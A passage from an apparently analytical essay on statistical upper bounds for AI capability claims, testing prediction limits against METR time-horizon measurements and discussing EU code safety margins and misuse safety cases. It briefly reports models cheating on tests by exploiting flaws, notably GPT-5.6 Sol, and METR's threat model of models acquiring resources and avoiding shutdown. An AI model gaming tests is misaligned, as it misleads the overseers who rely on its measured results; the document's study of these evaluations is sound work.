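R² is 0.98 and the scatter is 0.102 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical model is about 11% away from the line. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out in February 2026. For Opus 4.6, the line gives 8.1 hours, and the one-sided upper limits are as follows:

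| Limit | Hours |
|---|---|
| 95% for the mean | 9.2 |
| Jackknife+, 91% guaranteed coverage | 9.7 |
| 95% prediction | 10.2 |
| 95/95 tolerance | about 11.6 |
| METR's measurement | 12.0 |

All four limits failed. If the assumptions behind the prediction limit held, a model would be this far above its estimate less than 1% of the time. But GPT-5.3-Codex was below its estimate: its measured horizon was 5.8 hours, and the estimate was 6.7 hours.

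If both new models are added to the anchors, the scatter rises by about half, from 0.102 to 0.155, while R² falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. The prediction limit at Opus 4.6's score rises to 11.8 hours, which is still slightly below the model's measured result even though the fit now includes that model.

This failure is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, partly because Opus 4.6 was not chosen at random. It was already a known outlier, and anyone who searches past data for a failure will probably find one. The scores also differ from those an evaluator would have had in February 2026, because Donahue's method estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability together, so later models' results affect earlier models' scores. Even if Opus 4.6 were exchangeable with the anchors, the jackknife+ limit would fail up to 9% of the time.

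Repeating the test from an earlier date gives a more favorable result. In August 2025, an evaluator would have had six anchors, from o1 to GPT-5. The table shows the values, in hours, that a line fitted to those six gives for the next six models.

| New model | Estimate | 95% limit for the mean | 95% prediction limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
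| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.0 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Three models were above the line and three below it. The prediction limit covered all six, but it covered Opus 4.6 by only a few minutes. The limit for the mean did not cover Opus 4.6. The limit from six anchors did better than the one from ten because it was wider.

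The three sets of anchors give very different records:

| Anchors | New models | Above the limit for the mean | Above the prediction limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 released by June 2024 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 6 from o1 to GPT-5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 from o1 to GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rows overlap, so their counts cannot be added together. The counts suggest that the prediction limit works reasonably well while developers keep using similar methods, but that it can fail for nearly every model after a change of method. The limit for the mean failed at least once in each row.

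### Errors that all the measurements share

The measured 12.0 hours is uncertain, and METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours includes the 8.1 hours on the line. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so it is hard to tell how much longer a task it could manage. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the collection had 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

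The anchors have wide intervals too. GPT-5's runs from 1.9 to 6.8 hours, which implies a standard error of roughly 30%. If the errors in different models' horizons were independent, the anchors would lie about three times as far from the line as they do. Most of the error must therefore be shared by all the models, and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, attributes much of it to the choice of tasks.

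An error that affects every horizon equally does not show up in the scatter around the line. If a different set of equally suitable tasks had doubled every horizon, the line would be twice as high and R² would still be 0.98. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. The prediction limit of 10.2 hours therefore applies only to a new measurement with the same tasks, and an upper limit for the true horizon could easily be twice as high.

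This matters for inability claims because the harm threshold is fixed in advance. If every anchor study used tasks that were unusually hard for novices, all the measured uplifts would be too low, and the bound would be too low by a similar amount. To correct the bound, the evaluator would need at least a few studies with different tasks, rather than more anchors from similar studies.

### Published forecasts and what METR measured

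Forecasters also published predictions before METR's results came out, so the test could not be chosen afterwards. Donahue mentions a forecaster who, in an earlier post, fitted a weighted line to eight models from 2025 and predicted horizons of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR then measured 12.0 and 5.8 hours, so Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of a model it was predicted to nearly match.

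The same forecaster refitted the scores when Google released results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model did so well on one difficult benchmark that the benchmark appeared easier, and Opus 4.6's high result on it counted for less. GPT-5.3-Codex moved ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed. A developer who publishes a cut-off on a combined score like this also has to fix the scale, or a competitor's release can move a model across the cut-off.

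*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, used Anthropic's own capability index to forecast a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas Donahue forecast 16 hours. Both fits had an R² above 0.97, so neither forecaster could tell from the fit that the other might be right.

The consultant lowered the Mythos forecast to 33.8 hours after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that the release added a model to the chart, but all the earlier scores also changed slightly. Anthropic had used 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8 instead of the previous 25, and the author assumes that it recalculated the older scores on the smaller set. The forecast for Opus 4.7 also fell, from 18.8 to 15.4 hours. Both forecasts fell by almost a fifth without any new evidence about how long a task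 either model could complete.

METR's result could not show which forecast was better. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Bounds can therefore be hardest to check for the most capable models, where checking matters most.

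The 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, is shorter and was still within range. METR measured it at 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview. The consultant had predicted 5.5 hours, and Donahue had predicted 2.7 hours with a straight line and 1.4 hours with a curve.

The same data allow a test of the limits. A line fitted to the 80% horizons of the 12 models from o1 to Opus 4.6 gives 2.3 hours for Mythos Preview, with a 95% upper limit of 2.9 hours for the mean and 3.5 hours for a single new model. METR measured 3.1 hours, which is above the limit for the mean but below the limit for a single new model. This is a fairer test than the one with Opus 4.6 because all the data for the calculation were available a month before METR published its result.

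### Which version METR tested

The consultant disputes that METR's result shows the forecast was too high. METR tested a version from February or March, but the forecast was based on the score of the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. The post cites an AISI analysis that found a substantial gap between these versions on some cyberattack tests, and suggests that their software skills might differ too. When the post appeared, METR had not published a horizon for the launch version.

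The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports AISI's figures for one simulated attack on a network, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, an improvement at least this large would happen by chance 18% of the time.

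The dispute also affects the test of the limits, because Donahue's score for Mythos Preview, too, comes from Anthropic's published launch results. If the early version would have scored just over 2 points lower, its prediction limit would have been below the measured 3.1 hours, and the test would have counted as a failure. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by taking the score and the time measurement from the same version of each model, including every anchor.

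### METR's projection for OpenAI's models

METR itself published an upper bound in November 2025, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become capable enough within six months to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire resources and operate on their own without being shut down. Because a developer can use a model internally before release, METR needed to bound models that did not yet exist. It had no cheap scores for them, so it projected the trend in horizons over time:

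1. METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's horizons, each paired with a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its best estimate of that horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes.
2. It moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had already had similar models internally for that long.
3. It projected each pair forward and took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date.

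The bound for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most calculations of this kind would give less than 20 hours, and that a model would need more than that to be dangerous in the ways the report examined. It also said the calculation did not allow for breakthroughs or unusually large increases in computing power. OpenAI gave assurances about some of METR's other assumptions, for example that it had not suppressed the model's capabilities, but METR could not independently verify those assurances.

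The bound held for the OpenAI models that METR later measured, all of which had horizons less than half as long as the bound. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex had horizons of 5.9 and 5.8 hours. An AI-generated news item by Smith gives about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April.

The comparison is not exact because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. According to METR (2026), the collection grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes with the old tasks and is 3.4 hours with the new ones, which Donahue's table uses. If the change raised the later models' horizons by a similar proportion, those horizons would have been only about 4 hours with the old tasks, further below the bound.

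A single success is also weak evidence that a bound of this type is correct. A correct 97.5% bound holds 97.5% of the time, while a bad one might hold half the time, so one success raises the odds in favor of the correct bound by a factor of only 1.95. The three OpenAI models don't count as three separate tests, because they come from one developer and METR measured them with largely the same tasks.

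The result also depended on how METR treated cheating. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, and METR counts these attempts as failures. If it had counted them as successes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would have been about 3 hours 48 minutes. Also leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval up to 17.4 hours. That interval, for a model that already existed, would have extended past METR's bound for models six months later.

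The choice of how to score cheating has since become more important. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours under the standard rules, but beyond the range the test can measure reliably if cheating counted as success. A developer could face the same choice in an uplift study if a model helps someone pass an assessment without teaching them the skill. The developer should decide how to score such cases before seeing the results.

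### A bound for one developer applied to others

METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12.0 hours in February 2026, and the early Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March, above the bound for April. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so its true horizon may have been lower. But an evaluator who had applied the bound to all developers would probably have been wrong within five months.

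Experts had the same trouble predicting time horizons. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. By early March, she thought this was much too low and expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if the horizon could still be measured.

A projection over time also fails if progress speeds up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the main estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If horizons had been doubling every four months and then began doubling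 every two, six months of progress would multiply them by 8 instead of 2.8.

A bound based on an easily measured score is less vulnerable to this problem. If a faster pace raises models' scores and horizons together, each new model arrives sooner, but the relation between score and horizon can stay the same. The anchors would still go out of date sooner, because each new model would be further beyond their range.

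### Outcomes that the anchors do not measure

Even the outcome that takes more effort to measure may differ from the one that matters. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check for success, while much real work has neither. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November, is an update on newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

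*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects more broadly to inferring horizons from capability scores. It argues that such estimates greatly exceed the length of the research tasks that AI completes in practice at OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. If this is right, an upper bound based on the scores would be too high for real research, which is an error on the safe side. For uplift, the bound could instead be too low, because a person using the model can supply the judgement it lacks.

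### Intervals for larger models in known families

The best evidence that intervals can extend to new models comes from public benchmarks, where there are far more data. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. A family is a group of models with a similar design and training, such as the versions of Llama 3 in different sizes. They describe each model by four skills, and a skill depends on the family and on the model's size and amount of training data:

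skill = family effect + β × (features of the model).

Each benchmark score then varies around a value determined by the skills. The family effect is the "latent variable", which is not observed directly. It allows models in one family to be better than models of the same size in another, a difference that would appear as scatter around a single line fitted to all models.

To predict a larger model's score in a known family, Cai and colleagues draw plausible values for the coefficients, then a family effect that fits the smaller models' scores. They draw a score from the resulting distribution and repeat all three steps many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the simulated scores, so it includes the uncertainty from all three draws, much like the simulation methods for meta-analysis.

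Cai and colleagues tested the intervals on models they had left out of the fit, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores, but the main text doesn't give a percentage, so the result can't be compared closely with 95%. The intervals for one model also share skills and a family effect, so they tend to contain or miss the observed scores together.

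The test is still relevant because the new models were larger than the other models from their families in the data, as a frontier model usually is. But the fit already included those smaller models. For a new family, the family effect could be anywhere in the range seen across families, so the interval would be much wider. Cai and colleagues treat even a fine-tuned model as a separate family because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. A frontier model with a new training method would also count as a separate family.

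The method also needs much more data than anchor studies provide. Six anchors are too few to estimate a family effect for each developer, four skills and the coefficients that connect them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's intervals for public benchmarks also had accurate coverage, but they too used thousands of scores. The bladder-cancer study fitted only nine trials, and its interval contained the result of an outside trial, but that was a single trial of a similar treatment.

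### What reweighting can repair

Conformal methods can relax the exchangeability assumption by weighting the anchors unequally. Suppose new models tend to score higher than the anchors, but models with the same score still scatter around the line in the same way. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The evaluator weights each anchor by how common its score is among new models, divided by how common it is among anchors. Estimating these weights requires only scores, which are easy to obtain.

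The new model gets a weight by the same rule. The evaluator then sorts the anchors by error and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest error, until they reach a share of 1 − α of the total. The total includes the new model's weight. The error at that point is the allowance, and the highest coverage the method can guarantee is

1 − (new model's weight ÷ total weight).

With equal weights, this is n/(n + 1), as before. In the invented example with a line fixed in advance, suppose scores of 50 or more have a weight of 3 and lower scores a weight of 1. The six anchors have a combined weight of 12, and the new model, which scores 60, has a weight of 3. The highest possible guarantee falls from 86% to 80%. Reweighting corrects for the shift towards higher scores, but the low-scoring anchors now contribute less, so the evaluator has less information.

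Reweighting cannot give a finite bound for a new model if no anchor could have scored as high, because the new model's weight is then infinite. Every anchor scored lower than Opus 4.6, so a finite bound required an assumption about the shape of the relation at higher scores.

Weighting anchors by score also does not help if a new training method makes models with a given score more capable than before, because the weights depend only on the score. An evaluator could instead give more weight to recent anchors, which may resemble the next model more closely. Suppose the new model has a weight of 1, and each anchor has 80% of the weight of the model after it. The anchors' weights can then never add up to more than 4, so the guarantee cannot exceed 80% even with unlimited anchors. A 95% guarantee would require each anchor to have at least 95% of the weight of the model after it, which hardly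 favors recent models.

If the distribution of the new model's error overlaps with that of the anchors' errors by at least 90%, coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points, so six equally weighted anchors would still guarantee 76% coverage. But an evaluator cannot measure the overlap without expensive results for models like the new one.

Some methods widen the bound after a failure and narrow it slightly after a success. Over a long series of results, this brings the failure rate close to its target even if the relation keeps changing. At one or two anchor studies a year, the series would be too short for that. These methods would also widen the bound only after an anchor study had shown that a model was above it, and by then the developer might already have released that model without safeguards.

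## How much confidence to demand, and what to do when the bound is too wide

Most of the bounds so far have used 95% confidence, which is only a convention. An evaluator who can put rough values on the two possible mistakes can derive the level from them. Let L be the cost of clearing a model that is above the harm threshold, C the cost of holding back a model that is below it, and p the chance that the model is above it. Clearing the model has an expected cost of p × L, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Clearing is cheaper when

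p < C ÷ (C + L).

A 5% standard is therefore right if wrongly clearing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding one back. In the example, the model with a score of 60 has about a 2.6% chance of exceeding the threshold of 40, so the evaluator should clear it only if a wrong clearance is less than about 38 times as bad as a wrong hold.

| Cost ratio, L ÷ C | Accepted risk | Prediction limit at a score of 60 | Cut-off |
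|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| 19 | 5% | 37.2 | 64.9 |
| 39 | 2.5% | 40.1 | 59.8 |
| 99 | 1% | 44.6 | 52.2 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 60.2 | None |

Accepting a 2.5% risk corresponds to using the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval. The model passes the one-sided 95% standard by almost 3 points but fails the two-sided one by about a tenth of a point, so readers can't tell whether it passes if the developer reports only "95%".

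At 0.1%, no score is low enough to pass, because six anchors leave too much doubt about the scatter. With unlimited anchors and the same line and scatter, this model's risk would be 0.09% and it would pass, if the errors are still normally distributed that far from the line.

Strict standards also need more and better test data. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. That is almost the same as the 299 trials with no successes needed for a 1% upper limit on a success rate. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible to complete, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

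### What goes into the costs

The formula treats every model above the threshold as equally harmful. In the example, there is about a 0.4% chance that the model's uplift exceeds 50 points. If an uplift that large does ten times as much harm as one just above 40, this chance accounts for nearly two-thirds of the expected harm from clearing the model. That 0.4% is also the part of the calculation that depends most on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

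A developer that sets its own confidence level may demand too little, because it loses revenue when it holds a model back, while most of the damage from a biological attack would fall on others. Suppose wrongly clearing a model causes 99 times the total loss of wrongly holding it back, which implies a 1% standard, and the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage. Counting only its own losses, the developer would accept a risk of about 9%. It would clear the model with a score of 60, but a regulator counting all the damage would not. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the level, and to do so before the results are in.

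The cost of holding a model back, C, also depends on the length of the delay. If the developer could run an anchor study and release the model six months later, C is the cost of six months' delay rather than the full value of the model, and this lower C makes the standard stricter.

The 2.6% comes from a prediction limit, which does not strictly give the probability for this one model that the cost rule needs. A Bayesian evaluator with no prior information about the line or the scatter would also get 2.6%, but one who knew that dangerous models were common among new releases would get a higher figure. The 2.6% also leaves out the risk that the method's assumptions fail. With the earlier allowance for that risk, the total is about 7%, and the model fails even the 5% standard.

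### How mistakes add up

A 5% risk of wrongly clearing each model becomes a large risk over many releases. If an evaluator tests twenty models that are exactly at the threshold, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With a 1% risk per model, it is 18%.

Most cleared models will not be at the cut-off. Clearing twenty models that each score 60 would carry a 41% chance of at least one mistake, and clearing twenty that each score 45 would carry a chance of about 9%.

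Independence would require a separate set of anchors for each model. If the developer uses the same six anchors for all twenty borderline models, the chance of at least one mistake falls to roughly 35%. But the average number of mistakes is still one, so when mistakes happen, there are nearly three on average. Sharing anchors is therefore worse if the harms compound or regulators need time to react, and better if the main concern is whether any mistake happens.

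An evaluator could limit the total risk over twenty clearances to 5% by allowing only 0.25% for each. In the example, this would lower the cut-off from 64.9 to 35.6, and only two of the six anchors have scores that low. Six anchors are therefore far too few to support such a guarantee across all of a developer's releases.

### Who has to prove what

Supporters of strict bounds argue that whoever claims a model is safe bears the burden of proof. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to comply with the AI Act, tends to support this view. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code recognize the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

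*Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes how a team at Anthropic tried to build tests that would support claims that a model falls below a harm threshold. Duvenaud says it is very hard to make a convincing case from a few examples that a model cannot do something. The team also struggled to set thresholds, because a real attack might require different levels of skill in hacking, planning and social engineering, and the researchers felt unable to defend any particular combination.

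Yet with so few anchors, shifting the burden to the critics could mean that no test result would ever stop a release. Suppose a regulator could hold back a model only after showing with 95% confidence that its uplift exceeds 40 points. The lower prediction limit would have to be above 40, which requires a score of 121, but the test stops at 100. Developers would also benefit from collecting less data, since fewer anchors would make danger even harder to prove. When the burden is on the developer, more data usually help it to clear a safe model.

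The main argument against very strict bounds is that people will stop paying attention to them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening AI companies. They call for reliable evaluations that do not depend on highly conservative choices.

The concern is realistic. Under the favorable assumptions used earlier, the 95/95 tolerance limit rejects a safe model with a score of 60 about 71% of the time, and the prediction limit rejects it 19% of the time. Suppose that 2 of every 100 such models are dangerous and that both limits reject them. About 3% of the models rejected by the tolerance limit would then be dangerous, compared with about 10% of those rejected by the prediction limit. A manager who had seen thirty false alarms in a row might well overrule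 the next alarm.

Some of this excess caution comes from adding separate allowances for each error. If three independent errors are equally large and normally distributed, and an evaluator adds a 95% allowance for each, the resulting bound has 99.8% confidence, though a reader would assume 95%. The evaluator can avoid this by combining the errors in one calculation and choosing the confidence level once, at the end. The burden then stays on the developer but is no heavier than intended.

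### An upper limit that METR did not believe

Evaluators sometimes get an upper bound they think is too high. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR considered the upper end likely to be noise from limited data and said it did not have enough long tasks to set a confident upper bound. Based on its staff's experience with the model and on other benchmarks, METR also said it would be surprised if the true horizon were more than 20 hours.

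The explanation is plausible. To estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail most of them, and it had only 14 that take people 8 hours or more. METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks, and a sample that happens to include few of the model's failures on long tasks can produce a very high estimate of that length.

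A few weeks later, a main author of METR's original time-horizon paper wrote in a note about the same interval that "we mean those error bars", and had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The comment concerns the middle of the range more than its upper end, but it fits poorly with treating part of the interval as unbelievable.

METR then collected evidence that could have shown its explanation to be wrong. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates made with the enlarged task collection and with new software to run the tests. The separate results for Opus 4.5 show which change mattered:

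| Tasks | Software | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4.8 hours | 1.7 to 21 hours |
| Old | New | 4.5 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| New | New | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The upper limit stayed at about 21 hours with the new software alone and fell to 12 hours when METR added the tasks. This supports METR's view that the old limit came from a lack of long tasks.

The confirmation is only partial, because most of the old tasks are also in the new collection, and METR measured how long people take for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, which gives less support to an evaluator who disbelieved the upper part of that model's interval. Later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons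 by up to 20%. Resampling tasks does not reveal this kind of error, because every resample repeats it.

The problem also came back quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger collection as nearly saturated, and the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post, objects that METR's chart cut off the top of that interval, so readers could not see that Opus 4.6 might be far ahead of the trend.

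### When setting a bound aside is legitimate

METR's explanation shows why the upper bound was high, but a lack of long tasks is not evidence that a model fails at them. An inability claim therefore lacks support until evaluators collect more data. The other evidence METR mentioned, such as benchmark results, could justify lowering the bound, but an evaluator who relies on it should calculate a new bound that includes it rather than dismiss the old one as noise.

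Even then, the new bound may leave out a source of uncertainty that the old one covered. The line fitted earlier to benchmark scores gave Opus 4.5 a 95% prediction limit of 6.5 hours, far below 20 hours, but it does not account for the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

Setting bounds aside also changes the error rate, because evaluators rarely question a bound that gives the answer they expected. Suppose a model at the threshold would pass 5% of the time, and the evaluator dismisses one failed bound in ten. The model would then pass 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 14.5%, of the time. An evaluator can limit this by writing down in advance which problems would invalidate a bound in either direction, such as the model failing fewer than a set number of tasks. With such a rule, METR could have declared before testing that its task collection was too easy to give an upper limit for Opus 4.5.

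METR handled its own case fairly well. It published the full interval, explained why it doubted the upper end, and then added tasks. Adding them later was reasonable because METR was estimating a capability, not deciding whether to release a model. A developer who clears a model before adding the tasks can't justify the delay that way.

### Safety margins in the EU's code of practice

According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

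The code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to account for uncertainty about whether capabilities will improve after the assessment, whether testers brought out everything the model can do, and whether users can get around safeguards. It does not specify a number or confidence level for the margin, or require developers to derive it from an interval. The closest it comes to a statistical method is mentioning the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could take this into account by comparing its past bounds with later outcomes, but the results for time horizons suggest that few developers would have enough outcomes to learn much.

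In the example, the prediction limit of 37.2 is 2.8 points below the threshold, and that gap has to cover everything else on this list. If better tools released after the assessment were expected to add 3 points of uplift, the model would fail. So a margin derived from an interval is only part of the margin the code requires.

The code's rules for "similarly safe or safer" models come closer to addressing the problem of relying on inexpensive scores. A developer can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if a new model scores no higher than a safe reference model on inexpensive benchmarks and the developer finds no other reason to expect more risk. The developer must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide" safety margin. The reference model doesn't need an anchor study. It may be one that has passed a full assessment, or one that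 was already on the market when the code came out, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to consider it unsafe.

This compares the new model with a single reference model instead of using a fitted relation. If the real differences around the line are 2.6 points, as assumed earlier, the uplifts of two models with the same score typically differ by about 3.7 points. Even if the developer knew the slope and the scatter exactly, the new model would have to score about 12 points lower than the reference for the developer to be 95% sure that it helps no more. The code allows small increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, so a developer might defend a narrower margin, but it would have to know how uplift varies with the score.

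Developers have to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that explains their criteria and a report on each model that gives details of the margin. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the margin came from an interval or from judgment.

Developers' public statements can be too vague for a regulator to tell how wide the uncertainty was or how much of it the developer was prepared to accept. Clymer and colleagues quote two examples from 2025. OpenAI wrote that several evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards.

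### What to do when the bound is above the threshold

Under the code, a developer whose model does not meet the criteria must not simply proceed. It can withhold the model or restrict access, add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. The example shows what the alternatives would involve for the model with a score of 60 if the regulator demanded a 1% standard. The model's limit of 44.6 is too high for that standard.

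A developer can study the model directly in an anchor study, which replaces the uncertainty about the model's distance from the threshold with the study's own sampling error. With 76 people per group, the standard error is about 7 points, so the measured uplift would have to be below 24 for the 99% upper limit to stay under 40. If the model's true uplift is 27.5, that would happen only about 30% of the time. With about 450 people per group, the standard error falls to 3 points and the chance of passing rises to 97%. The developer has to count every study it runs, because if it ran up to three separate studies at a 5% standard and stopped at the first success, a model exactly at the threshold would pass 14% of the time.

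One option is to add anchors. With twelve anchors at the same six scores, and the line and scatter unchanged, the 99% limit would fall to 39.3 and the model would pass. But the six extra studies would take about three years, and their results could just as well increase the scatter. For a single release, studying the model itself is quicker and also adds an anchor for later models.

The developer could make a weaker claim, such as an uplift below 40 points with 97% confidence, or below 45 with 99%. Either may be useful to a regulator, but neither meets the standard, and changing the standard after seeing the result would defeat its purpose. A weaker claim is honest if the developer changes the release to match, for example by giving access only to vetted users.

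**Rely on safeguards.** Clymer and colleagues set out how a developer could argue that a model is safe to release even though it can help with harm. Skilled testers try to get answers to harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need to evade the safeguards. The expected harm per year is

attempts × damage per success × average chance of success,

where the chance of success depends on how much time a person spends. If a novice would need 60 days of work with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another 40, the novice has the same chance after 100 days as someone with the unprotected model has after 60. Many people would give up before then, which lowers the average.

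An upper bound on uplift is still useful in such an argument because it limits how much the safeguards have to achieve. To keep the total risk of error at 1%, the developer could allow 0.5% for the bound and 0.5% for the safeguards. The upper bound would then rise to 48.5 points, and the safeguards would be sufficient if the developer could show with 99.5% confidence that they reduce uplift by at least 18%.

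That confidence would be hard to establish. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and a method that defeats the safeguards on every request could remove the whole reduction in risk at once. They therefore want developers to keep testing after release and to fix problems, or restrict access, within a month. In a simulation with invented inputs, the risk exceeded the threshold three months after such a method appeared, but a month would be too slow if an attacker needed only days.
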